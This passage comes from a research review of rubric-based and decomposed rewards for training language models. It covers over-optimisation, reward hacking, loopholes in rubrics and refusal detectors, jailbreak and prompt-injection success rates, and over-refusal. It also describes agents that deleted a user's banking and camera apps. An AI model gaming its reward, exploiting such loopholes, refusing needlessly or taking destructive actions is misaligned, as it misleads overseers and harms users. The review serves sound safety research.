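Yudkowsky concludes that designers should define a limited set of approved strategies instead of forbidding bad ones one at a time. Refusals suit this approach. OpenAI's rules for a hard refusal describe a brief apology and a statement of inability, which can be written in only a limited number of ways. No similar description could cover every good answer to a medical question, or every safe and useful answer to a borderline request. For answers like these, developers will probably have to keep revising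 the list of terms, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend, and the benefit will depend on how soon they notice each new fault.

### What a single score leaves out

A single-score reward model can also miss a quality if the people comparing answers overlooked it or if it rarely varied in their examples. OpenAI's first human-data reward model, for example, missed needless refusals. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues concluded that learned reward models are "almost certainly hackable" and that developers should validate the resulting policies before deployment. They also acknowledged that developers had usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice.

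A single score may still leave out less than a rubric does. A reward model scores the whole answer, so its score can reflect qualities that nobody wrote down, as the rubric-free judges' ratings did when they marked down long and inaccurate answers. With a rubric, a quality outside the criteria can affect the score only if it influences one of the grader's verdicts. However, Mahmoud and colleagues used the rubric-free ratings only for evaluation. A policy trained on those ratings might have found other ways to get high ones.

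The clearer advantage of a rubric over a reward model, which has no list of criteria, is that an inspector can look for omissions before training. Anyone with the text of the medical criteria could have calculated that only 8.6% of the weight penalised faults, and asked whether that was enough for a system that gives medical advice.

Finding what a rubric omits takes some imagination, and the people who wrote it are likely to overlook the same qualities again. Records of past failures can help an inspector, as can answers that score well on the rubric but that people dislike.

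## Do decomposed rewards resist over-optimisation better than a single score?

An inspector can look for omissions in a rubric before training, but that does not show whether the rubric resists exploitation by a policy better than a single score does. A fair test would use the same underlying model, data and amount of optimisation for both kinds of reward, and track true quality as the reward rises. The closest published test dates from 2023, and more recent experiments mostly compare rubric methods with each other. Together they give little reason to think that splitting a reward into terms prevents over-optimisation. In medicine at least, adding up the separate grades seems to make over-optimisation worse.

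### Fourteen weights against three billion parameters

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, had a language model grade each answer from 1 to 10 on 13 features, such as helpfulness, factual accuracy, readability and bias. Length was a fourteenth feature. Logistic regression then found the weights that best predicted which of two answers people preferred:

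P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(Σ *λₖ*(*rₖ*(*a*) − *rₖ*(*b*))).

Here *rₖ* is an answer's standardised score on feature *k*, *λₖ* is that feature's weight, and σ converts any number into a probability. The reward for a single answer is Σ *λₖrₖ*.

For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model, to give each answer one overall score. One version of the decomposed reward also used Flan-T5-XL as the grader, so these two rewards had the same underlying model and preference data. A second version used GPT-3.5 as the grader.

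Go and colleagues used best-of-*n* selection, which samples *n* answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward, instead of training a policy. Optimisation pressure grows slowly with *n*. The selected answers drift from the model's usual ones by ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.8 for 16 samples and 4.5 for 256.

Measuring over-optimisation requires a known true reward, so the researchers used an existing reward model as a stand-in. They labelled the training pairs with it and fitted each kind of reward to those labels. They then selected answers with the fitted rewards and checked whether the stand-in's score rose as well. In a separate test, they fitted the rewards to real human preferences and asked Claude 2 to compare the best of 16 answers with a random one from the same batch.

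| Reward | Correlation with true score, HH-RLHF | Correlation with true score, SHP | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposed, GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Decomposed, Flan-T5 | 0.926 | 0.928 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Single score, Flan-T5 | 0.665 | 0.057 | 58.8% | 56.4% |

HH-RLHF contains conversations with an AI assistant, and SHP contains replies to online posts. A correlation of 1 means the true score rose every time selection became stricter. For the single score on SHP, the correlation was almost zero, so stricter selection did not consistently improve the true score.

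The proposed explanation is that a reward with only 14 weights can't overfit much, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn accidental patterns from a few thousand comparisons. To test this, Go and colleagues fitted two copies of each reward to separate halves of the data, selected answers with one copy and scored them with the other. The decomposed copies still agreed closely at *n* = 256, while the single-score copies increasingly disagreed. The decomposed copies needed only about 500 comparisons each to become consistent.

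### How much of the gain came from splitting the score?

Most of the improvement in win rate seems to have come from prompting a general-purpose model instead of fine-tuning it on a small data set. In an appendix to the same paper, Go and colleagues prompted Flan-T5 to grade helpfulness alone and selected answers by that grade. These answers won 70.7% of the time on HH-RLHF, compared with 74.2% for all 14 features and 75.4% for the best six, with standard errors of 3 to 4 points. Using a single grade, without decomposition, therefore gave about three-quarters of the improvement over the fine-tuned reward model.

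Go and colleagues similarly suggest that their fine-tuned model may have had too little data to learn from. A single-score reward model trained on more data won 82.9% of the time on HH-RLHF, slightly more than either decomposed version. But they did not test the helpfulness grade for over-optimisation, so the additional features may still have mattered there.

The main comparison has other limits. Both data sets concern helpfulness, not safety. The researchers tested the GPT-3.5 version only up to 16 samples, so its near-perfect correlations cover much weaker selection than the others, and its win rates come from a single trial. On SHP, the win rates of the two Flan-T5 rewards are too close to tell apart. Best-of-*n* selection is also limited to answers the original model already writes, whereas reinforcement learning can make a policy produce answers it would almost never have written before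 training, which creates more opportunities to exploit a flaw in the reward.

The 14 fitted weights were also hard to interpret. With GPT-3.5 as the grader, helpfulness had the largest weight (0.246) and readability had 0.184. With Flan-T5, helpfulness had only 0.037 and readability had −0.120, so making an answer more readable without changing anything else would lower its reward. Because the features overlap, a positive weight on one can be offset by a negative weight on another. An inspector could easily misread the negative readability weight as evidence that the developers wanted unreadable answers.

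Two other early studies addressed narrower problems. ODIN (2024) split a learned reward into a length part and a quality part, and discarded the length part before training the policy. This protects against one exploit that developers already knew about. Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) combined several reward models and found that correlations between them shift the point where over-optimisation begins. A developer who finds a safe limit for each term separately may therefore have the wrong limits for the combination. Both predate the practice of writing a new rubric for every prompt.

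### The readable sum lost to a single rating

Gunjal and colleagues got their best results from a rubric reward that gave a single overall rating, which is less readable than a weighted sum. They used the same criteria for both rewards, but compared the quality of the trained models, not how quality changes under heavier optimisation.

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) score each answer against a checklist written for that instruction. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rubric Dropout* that this work and Gunjal and colleagues' both train on a fixed rubric for each prompt and evaluate quality on the same kind of task. A checklist could beat a reward model at the end of a moderate training run and still fail in a longer one or on unfamiliar tasks.

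*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* has the cleanest test of the combining step. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical prompts for 300 steps, with three runs for each reward. They kept the criteria and the algorithm the same and changed only how they combined the verdicts into a number. They then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each question, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that a group of physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The policy never trained on the physicians' criteria.

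| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One rating from a grader that reads the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

The weighted sum, which is the easiest of these rewards to inspect, reduced appropriateness the most and produced the smallest gain in coverage. The result was similar in an 8B model, where appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5 with the sum and to 47.6 with the single rating. Most of the fall came early. In repeated 4B runs with more checkpoints, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps with the sum.

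A developer could have seen the problem in the logs, but changing the weights or shortening the answers would have done little to fix it. When the researchers tripled the weights of the most critical criteria and set those for formatting and duplicates to zero, appropriateness stayed at 25.3. Halving the maximum answer length raised it only to 27.1.

The advantage of the single rating depends on the subject. In dialogue, the single rating recovered most of what the sum had lost. In science, it recovered at most 3.2 of about 11 points, and in writing, the sum improved appropriateness by 16 points. The scores come from a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But its judgements agreed with physicians' nearly as well as the physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced F1 measure). A second evaluator from another company gave much lower scores but ranked the models in nearly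 the same order.

This experiment shows that a developer can define what matters in separate terms and still lose much of the benefit by adding up the verdicts. It does not compare a rubric with an ordinary reward model, because the grader that gives one rating still receives every criterion.

### Criteria that must hold together

The same paper proposes protocol-level rubrics, which change the combining step but keep some structure for an inspector to read. A language model sorts the 20 to 30 criteria for a prompt into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task. In an urgent medical case, these might be ruling out an emergency, investigating the cause and deciding what the patient should do. The model then rewrites each group as a paragraph that ends with a failure clause, such as "fails if it delays urgent care". If *Sₖ* is 1 when an answer meets everything in group *k* and 0 otherwise,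 and *Wₖ* is the total weight of the group's criteria, the reward is

*R* = Σ *WₖSₖ* / Σ *Wₖ*.

Grouping criteria changes how much the policy gains from meeting an easy one. Suppose a group has three criteria, each with a weight of 1. Meeting the easy one would always add 1 to a plain sum, but in the group it adds 3 if the answer also meets the other two and nothing otherwise. If the policy meets each of the other two 20% of the time, independently, meeting the easy one adds 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12 on average. If it meets each of them 90% of the time, the average is 2.43. The policy therefore gains most from meeting a criterion when it already usually meets the others in the group.

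The researchers could see the difference before they trained anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and recorded how many points each edit gained or lost:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | Protocol-level rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
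| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The last row gives a rough idea of the noise. Under the weighted sum, deleting the most important advice lowered the score by less than a trivial paraphrase raised it. Comparing score changes this way is a useful audit for any reward, with or without separate terms, because it needs only sample answers and access to the scores.

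Training with protocol-level rubrics gave an appropriateness score of 36.8 and coverage of 35.0, practically the same as training with the single rating. The rubrics had a clearer advantage in science, where they recovered 7.5 points. However, the groups are still added together, and the policy still learned to write too much. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training and 11,700 with the plain sum. Two evaluators who compared answers without a rubric disagreed about whether the policy was better than the untrained model.

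The strict all-or-nothing rule was not essential. Giving partial credit for each group led to an appropriateness score of 36.3, and merging everything into one group led to 36.9, though with lower coverage. A softer kind of partial credit, which replaces each yes-or-no verdict with the grader's probability of "yes", may help less than expected. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* notes that confident graders give probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the result is much like a plain verdict.

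Protocol-level rubrics, which rewrite each group of criteria as one paragraph, make a reward quicker to read but harder to diagnose. An inspector has three verdicts to read instead of 30, but if an answer fails a group, the inspector can't see which of the ten requirements it missed, because the grader returns one verdict per group. The rewriting may also change what the criteria meant. Automatic checks confirm that every criterion belongs to exactly one group, but they don't test whether the new paragraph is accurate. Developers could avoid both problems by grading the original criteria separately and applying the grouping rule in code, but the paper did not test this.

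Using rubrics to select training answers worked better than any of these rewards. The researchers also fine-tuned the model on a published set of answers, each chosen as the best of six by rubric score. The resulting model scored 66.3 for appropriateness, well above the untrained model, and about the same on coverage as the model trained with protocol-level rubrics. This isn't a matched comparison, because the model imitated finished answers instead of learning from its own attempts. But the result fits the idea that a rubric can be good enough to choose among a few answers and still fail when a policy optimises against it for hundreds of steps.

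### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues tried to make a rubric harder to exploit by changing which criteria count at each step. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GRPO on medical and science rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, the much more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the models' answers to separate test questions.

The ordinary runs show that a model can over-optimise a decomposed reward in the same way as a single score. In the largest model's medical run, the score from the stronger grader peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger grader's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

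Rubric Dropout removes a random share of the criteria at each step, always keeping at least three. The reward becomes

*R* = Σ *mₖwₖgₖ* / Σ *mₖwₖ*,

where *mₖ* is 1 if criterion *k* stays and 0 if it goes. All answers to the same prompt face the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly.

Randomly dropping criteria is meant to make narrow exploits less reliable. Suppose two answers are each 6 points ahead of their group, one because of a single criterion and the other because of six criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers keep an average lead of 3 points. But the first answer's lead is either 6 or 0, while the second's is usually between 2 and 4, so the policy gets a steadier signal from answers that are better on many criteria. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not as an established mechanism.

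These are the stronger grader's average scores over steps 400 to 600, after over-optimisation had set in:

| Model size | Medical, no dropout | Medical, 30% | Medical, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

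The science results are encouraging. The medical gains are small, and nearly every figure comes from a single training run. The researchers ran only one setting twice, the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout. It scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, so the largest medical gain in the table disappeared when they repeated it.

Dropout also slowed the decline but did not prevent it. After its peak, the largest science model lost 16.4 points with 50% dropout and 21.5 without. Peak scores were similar with and without dropout, so a developer who could check progress with a stronger grader might do nearly as well by stopping at the peak. In the largest medical model, dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria on which the answers differed most also gave slightly worse results, perhaps because it concentrated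 training on whatever the policy was learning to exploit.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same behaviour and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time, and the policy can still earn points for that behaviour the rest of the time. So Yang and colleagues tried dropping similar criteria together. Scores from the stronger grader rose by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the 2.8 comes from a comparison with the weaker of the two repeated runs. In the other pair of runs, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

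Randomly dropping criteria makes the reward harder to audit, because the published rubric no longer describes the reward at any particular step. Good records can solve most of this problem. The software derives each random choice from the prompt's identifier and the step number, so an inspector with the code can reconstruct which criteria counted. The grader still judges every criterion, so developers can log the full score without extra grading. An outsider with only the rubric would know what the policy was rewarded for on average, but could not explain any single update.

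In safety training, the method would need an exception for criteria that must always count. If the dropped half of the criteria included "gives disallowed instructions", an unsafe answer would not be penalised for those instructions at that step. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers could exempt such criteria from being dropped, but they did not test this.

### Repairing the rubric before training

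The third repair looks for loopholes in the rubric and leaves the training algorithm unchanged. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about the capital of France whose rubric checks only whether the answer names Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia would get full marks. In the paper's method, RubricArmor, a language model writes a response meant to pass every criterion but fail the task. If the grader passes it, a judge that cannot see the rubric decides whether the fault is real and serious. If so, another model revises the criteria. The method keeps the revision only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are still in place. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted change.

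The researchers first tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, against 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. The improvement on safety questions was small, from 89.9% to 91.6%. Accuracy reached only 71.7% when the attacker described possible weaknesses instead of writing out a complete flawed answer.

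They then trained three small Qwen models with GRPO on 2,000 real user requests. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure, but its lead varied. On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following that adjusts for length, RubricArmor raised the smallest model's win rate from 15.6% to 24.3%, while the best competing rubrics raised it to 22.8%. For Qwen3-4B, the win rate was 42.4% with RubricArmor and 42.2% with the best competitor.

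These results are only indirect evidence about over-optimisation, because the researchers compared finished models and did not report how reward and quality diverged during training. They also did not train a policy on a single-score reward model. However, the length adjustment makes it less likely that the policies won just by writing more, and the policies also improved on medical questions outside their training data.

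RubricArmor reduces readability the least. The rubric stays the same throughout training, each criterion is meant to check one thing, and the list hardly grows, with the average on one set of test questions rising from 4.36 criteria to 4.66. An auditor could also use the record of successful attacks to see which bad answers once passed and which change caught them. But the same language model serves as attacker, judge and repairer, so a fault it does not detect will probably remain. The repaired criteria are also added with equal weights, so a policy can still fail the most important one and make up the lost reward on others.

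## Are models trained on decomposed rewards safer under attack?

The over-optimisation experiments mostly measured whether answers stayed good during training. Safety training also has to work when people are trying to get a bad answer. Several teams have trained models on decomposed rewards and report lower attack success rates than with other methods, often with few needless refusals. But they nearly always changed something else along with the reward. In the study with the closest comparison, most of the improvement also appeared in models trained on a single score.

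### The QA-LIGN reward

In *QA-LIGN*, Dineen, Rrv and colleagues (2025) claim that decomposed rewards make safety training both easier to audit and more robust. Their reward can be read question by question, and they say their results suggest that "transparency enhances LLM safety". They started with an "uncensored" version of the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had its safety training removed, and trained it to be safe again.

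The reward covers three principles: harmlessness, honesty and helpfulness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini divided these into 40 dimensions, such as "child safety" and "clarity", and wrote 167 questions about them. Of these questions, 42 are gates, which are yes-or-no checks for serious violations. One asks whether the answer avoids giving specific steps or tools to cause harm. The other 125 ask for a grade from A to F. The grades become a reward in three steps:

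1. If an answer fails a gate, that dimension scores −1. Otherwise, the dimension gets the lowest of its grades, with A worth 1, B 0.5, C 0.1, D −0.5 and F −1.
2. Each principle's score is the average of its dimensions.
3. The reward is *r* = min(*s*_har, (*s*_har + *s*_hon + *s*_hlp)/3), where the three scores are for harmlessness, honesty and helpfulness.

The minimum means that an answer can never earn more than its harmlessness score. Suppose a user asks for a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types. Here are four results with invented grades:

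| Answer | Harmlessness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working code, fails on 8 of 14 harmlessness dimensions | −0.14 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.45 | −0.14 |
| Working code, fails on only 1 | 0.86 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Bare refusal | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Refusal with a safe alternative | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If the code fails on eight dimensions, the formula works as intended. A plain average would rank the code above the bare refusal, but the minimum puts it well below. If the code fails on only one dimension, however, it scores higher than both refusals, because the other 13 dimensions dilute the failure. With these numbers, the code would have to fail on at least five dimensions to score below the bare refusal.

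That matters because several harmlessness dimensions, such as child safety and inclusivity, have little to do with keyloggers. The grader can mark a question as not applicable, and if these dimensions drop out of the average, each failure counts for more. Even so, a developer who wanted one serious violation to decide the reward by itself would need a gate on the whole reward.

### A bonus for bad drafts

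A QA-LIGN model writes a draft, then a short reflection on what is wrong with it, then a revised answer. The grader scores the draft (*r*₁) and the revision (*r*₂) separately. If the revision is better, the total reward is

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + 10(*r*₂ − *r*₁) = 11*r*₂ − 9*r*₁.

If the revision is no better, the bonus gives way to a penalty of *r*₁ − *r*₂. The bonus encourages the model to correct itself, but it also makes a bad draft valuable. Suppose that the revision scores 0.8 every time:

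| Draft score | Revision score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| −0.5 | 0.8 | 13.3 |

The model receives eight times as much reward for an equally good final answer if its first draft is harmful. Dineen and colleagues found that harmful drafts persisted. Two team members read 50 drafts and judged 98% of them harmful. The team attributes this to the short training run and expects longer training to improve the drafts. But the formula gives the model an incentive to keep writing harmful drafts, although a good revision might be easier to write after a decent draft.

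A reader can find this fault with a little algebra, which supports the claim about auditing. But the fault comes from the bonus, not from any of the 167 questions, and it would be just as easy to find if *r*₁ and *r*₂ came from an opaque reward model.

### Results by benchmark

The training used 1,600 harmful requests in plain wording and ran for 100 steps. Dineen and colleagues compared the result with direct preference optimisation (DPO), an algorithm that learns from a fixed set of better and worse answers and doesn't sample new ones. They also trained two models with GRPO, using the published reward models Skywork and URM. Meta's classifier Llama Guard 3 then decided which answers were unsafe. These are the attack success rates, in per cent:

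| Test | Before training | DPO | DPO, 800 steps | GRPO, Skywork | GRPO, URM | QA-LIGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 91.2 | 82.2 | 56.2 | 50.7 | 46.7 | 34.5 |
| JailbreakBench | 81.3 | 64.0 | 38.7 | 39.7 | 41.3 | 36.7 |
| ALERT | 40.9 | 32.0 | 16.1 | 27.9 | 28.6 | 15.3 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 85.0 | 83.7 | 38.7 | 40.3 | 52.3 | 13.0 |
| StrongREJECT | 78.3 | 48.9 | 25.8 | 51.4 | 51.5 | 26.9 |
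| SORRY-Bench | 63.6 | 58.0 | 32.4 | 41.2 | 37.5 | 30.5 |
| HarmBench: model-written prompts | 72.0 | 47.8 | 9.9 | 50.5 | 44.7 | 34.0 |
| HarmBench: direct requests | 80.3 | 70.3 | 49.7 | 55.7 | 56.6 | 60.3 |
| HarmBench: human jailbreaks | 76.9 | 72.6 | 46.4 | 54.6 | 57.0 | 50.1 |
| HarmBench: GBDA | 65.8 | 55.3 | 36.0 | 53.1 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| HarmBench: PEZ | 77.3 | 68.6 | 42.1 | 54.5 | 57.4 | 54.5 |
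| HarmBench: UAT | 69.0 | 56.6 | 32.6 | 57.3 | 57.6 | 51.8 |
| HarmBench: AutoDAN | 92.7 | 93.0 | 80.3 | 54.1 | 55.2 | 52.6 |

GBDA, PEZ, UAT and AutoDAN are automated methods that search for wording that gets past a model's refusals.

Among the models trained for 100 steps, QA-LIGN has the lowest rate on ten of the 13 tests, though its lead on JailbreakBench is within the margin of error. On GBDA and PEZ, its results and margins of error match Skywork's to two decimal places, so someone probably copied the figures from one row to the other.

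The abstract's claim that QA-LIGN cuts attack success by "up to 68.7%" doesn't match any comparison in this table. The closest is a 67.8% reduction relative to the Skywork model on MaliciousInstruct, so the abstract may have two digits swapped. The largest reduction relative to the model before training is 85%. On the first six tests, QA-LIGN's reduction is 37% relative to Skywork, the best trained baseline. Dineen and colleagues report a 57% reduction "versus the best alternative" on these tests, but that figure is relative to 100-step DPO, the weakest trained baseline.

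All the models refused few harmless requests. Among the GRPO models, QA-LIGN and URM refused 0.67% and Skywork refused 1.0%, while DPO refused 4.8% and the longer DPO run 6.5%. The test had only 200 harmless prompts, so the three GRPO models differ by less than one refusal per round. The judge also counted any partial or hedged help as an answer, so a model that evaded a question could still have passed.

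These rates are lower than before, but about half of the HarmBench attacks still worked. The longer DPO run was safer on HarmBench (42.3% on average, against 50.9%), but it also led to more refusals. It had eight times as many steps but a quarter of the batch size, so it processed only about twice as many examples.

### How much came from splitting the reward?

The comparison with DPO can't show whether decomposing the reward makes a model safer under attack, because DPO is a different algorithm and the DPO models didn't learn to draft and revise. The two GRPO baselines are much closer comparisons. They started from the same fine-tuned model as QA-LIGN, used the same algorithm and also wrote drafts and revisions, but each was trained on scores from a reward model.

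| Average attack success | Before training | GRPO, Skywork | QA-LIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six tests | 73.4% | 41.9% | 26.3% |
| HarmBench | 76.3% | 54.5% | 50.9% |

Without the 167 questions, the Skywork model achieved about two-thirds of QA-LIGN's improvement on the first six tests and about 85% of the improvement on HarmBench. Decomposition could explain at most the remaining 16 points on the six tests and 4 points on HarmBench.

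Decomposition may explain less of the difference than this comparison suggests. Skywork and URM are general reward models, whereas QA-LIGN's questions put harmlessness first and its formula caps the reward at the harmlessness score. The grader was also a different model, and the bonus for improving on a draft may be another difference. Isolating the effect of decomposition would require a run in which the same grader reads the same principles but gives a single rating. Dineen and colleagues didn't include one among their main comparisons.

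The QA-LIGN appendix reports two further tests. In one, the QA-LIGN reward picked the preferred answer in 94.6% of pairs from an older set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. That is a good result, but the appendix doesn't compare it with a single rating from the same grader. In the other, the researchers used the grades in a variant of DPO, which separates the reward's effect from those of GRPO and the drafting. The models in this test already had safety training. Their scores on general benchmarks changed little, and the researchers gave no attack success rates.

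The manual and automatic results also differ widely. The two team members who checked those 50 AdvBench answers judged at most 2% of the revisions harmful. The automatic evaluation put the figure for AdvBench at 34.5%, equivalent to about 17 in 50, possibly because it counted answers with no revision as harmful. If so, some of the differences in the table could reflect how reliably each model finished its revision rather than how safe its revisions were.

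Dineen and colleagues also argue that many questions make reward hacking harder, since a policy "would need to simultaneously exploit all 167 classifiers". But one grader answers all the questions, and Feuer and colleagues found that graders tend to repeat a favourable impression across criteria. A policy also only has to fool the grader on the few questions its answer would otherwise fail.

### Grading what an agent does

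An AI agent can do harm without writing an unsafe sentence, for example by deleting the wrong files. The *RUBAS* reward therefore gives separate scores for which tools an agent uses, what arguments (inputs) it passes to them, what it tells the user and how helpful it is. Each score runs from −1 to 1, and the weights depend on the task:

| What is scored | Weight on harmful tasks | Weight on sensitive tasks | Weight on benign tasks |
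|---|---|---|---|
| Tool choice | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Arguments | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Response | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Helpfulness | 0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

When a task is labelled harmful, the agent earns no reward for being helpful, so it can't increase its reward by giving up safety for helpfulness. This protection depends on the label being right. GPT-5.1 wrote the 2,353 training tasks to specification, 2,000 of them harmful, so the labels were known in advance. A developer who trained on real requests would have to classify them first, and OpenAI's experience with mislabelled prompts suggests that some of those labels would be wrong.

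The designers compared their reward with two others under GRPO. One was the rule-based reward with three yes-or-no checks. The other was a single safe-or-unsafe verdict from Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier. The figures below are average risk scores over four agent-safety benchmarks, where lower is safer:

| Model | Before training | Three checks | Single verdict | RUBAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.7 | 24.2 | 26.0 | 15.9 |
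| Qwen3-14B | 54.8 | 26.4 | 27.7 | 24.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.1 | collapsed | collapsed | 28.2 |

"Collapsed" means that the trained model mostly repeated itself or stopped calling tools, in all three attempts.

The single-verdict baseline is fairer than most in this field because it uses the same algorithm as *RUBAS*. But Qwen3Guard received only the user's request and the agent's final message, while *RUBAS* also checked the tool calls. The classifier might have passed an agent that wiped a disk and then reported it politely. The rubrics also drew on GPT-5.1's information about which tasks were harmful, while the classifier had to infer this. The better results could therefore come from better information, and a single rating based on the full record might have done as well.

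The advantage also varies in size, from large for the 8B model to only 1.6 points over the three checks for the 14B model, and each result apparently comes from one training run. On openly malicious requests, the 8B model trained with the three checks already had a harm score of zero, so *RUBAS* could not improve on it. Its clearest gain was on Agent-SafetyBench, where the risk was 16.3%, compared with 29.4% for the three checks. That benchmark also supplied 565 of the 805 tool names in the training environments, though not its prompts or answers. Direct prompt injection, in which an attacker adds instructions to the prompt, still succeeded 47% of the time against the 8B model and 78% against the 14B model.

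The designers then removed one dimension at a time, on a model with a safety score of 84.1:

| Dimension removed | Change in safety | Change in tool-use accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Response | −12.0 | almost none |
| Tool choice | −5.7 | almost none |
| Arguments | +6.2 | −3.8 |
| Helpfulness | slight gain | −2.1 |

Removing the term for safe arguments made the model safer by these measures. The designers suggest that the model only appears safer and has become less reliable at completing tasks. They may be right, but an inspector still can't assume that a term with "safety" in its name makes a model safer. The experiment also tests only which terms are useful, not whether grading them separately helps.

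*RUBAS* does not measure over-refusal directly. The nearest substitute is the tool-use accuracy of the 8B model, which fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. *RUBAS* also gives an example in which a user asks an agent to clear "unnecessary" files and apps from a phone. Agents trained with supervised fine-tuning, the three checks or the single verdict deleted a camera app and a banking app. The RUBAS agent asked which apps to remove, which the paper describes as detecting the risk. However, in its printed reasoning the agent never mentions a risk and says only that it has no way to check how large the apps are.

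### Images combined with text

A harmless picture and a harmless question can add up to a dangerous request. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGRPO*, train a model to label the image, the text and the combination as safe or unsafe before it answers. GPT-5 supplied the correct labels for about 3,000 pairs, and the researchers dropped the uncertain ones. The reward is

*R* = *F* × (0.5*T* + 0.5*B*).

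*F* is a gate that is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 if not. *T* is 0 if the label for the combination is wrong. If that label is right, *T* is 0.5, plus 0.25 for each of the other two labels that is correct. *B* is 1 if the model labels the combination correctly and refuses or answers as it should.

Ordinary code can calculate all of this once the correct labels exist, which makes it the easiest of these rewards to check. A loophole is also easy to find, because the code detects refusals by looking for words such as "sorry", "cannot" and "unsafe". If a user sends a photo of somebody else's front door and asks how to get in, a reply that begins "Sorry you're having trouble" and then explains how to pick the lock would count as a refusal and, with the right labels, earn the full reward of 1. A good answer about kitchen knives that warned against an "unsafe" grip would count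 as a needless refusal and earn only 0.5.

The policy doesn't seem to have relied on this loophole, judging by the results for the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Average safety, three jailbreak tests | Safety on SIUO | Refusals on MOSSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90.6 | 89.9 | 27.0% |
| VLGuard | 96.9 | 90.4 | 98.3% |
| ECSO | 94.5 | 89.8 | 29.0% |
| Think-in-Safety | 97.9 | 91.3 | 68.7% |
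| SafeGRPO | 99.2 | 93.9 | 24.3% |

SIUO tests pairs that are dangerous only in combination, and MOSSBench measures over-refusal.

The methods differed sharply in over-refusal. VLGuard and Think-in-Safety both made the model safer but also made it refuse most of the harmless requests. Rong and colleagues give a needless refusal a behaviour score of zero, the same as an unsafe answer, which probably helped limit over-refusal. A single-score reward that penalised needless refusals might have had the same effect.

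None of these baselines tests that, because VLGuard and Think-in-Safety train on example answers, and ECSO works while the model is in use, without any training. Rong and colleagues therefore changed the algorithm, the data and the reasoning format as well as the reward. Their training data also included examples from VLGuard and 300 harmful texts turned into images like those in FigStep. Both VLGuard and FigStep are among the jailbreak tests.

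### From refusal rules to safe answers

The idea of separating safety from helpfulness is older than these methods. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues asked annotators to judge the two qualities separately, and trained a reward model for helpfulness and a "cost model" for harm. Training raised the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit:

maximise *E*[*R*] subject to *E*[*C*] ≤ *d*.

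In practice, the algorithm maximises *R* − *λC* and raises *λ* when the model is too harmful. Girgis and colleagues adjust their safety weights in much the same way. Safe RLHF is now mainly of historical interest because it used a 7-billion-parameter model that was weak even then, and both scores came from neural networks that nobody could interpret.

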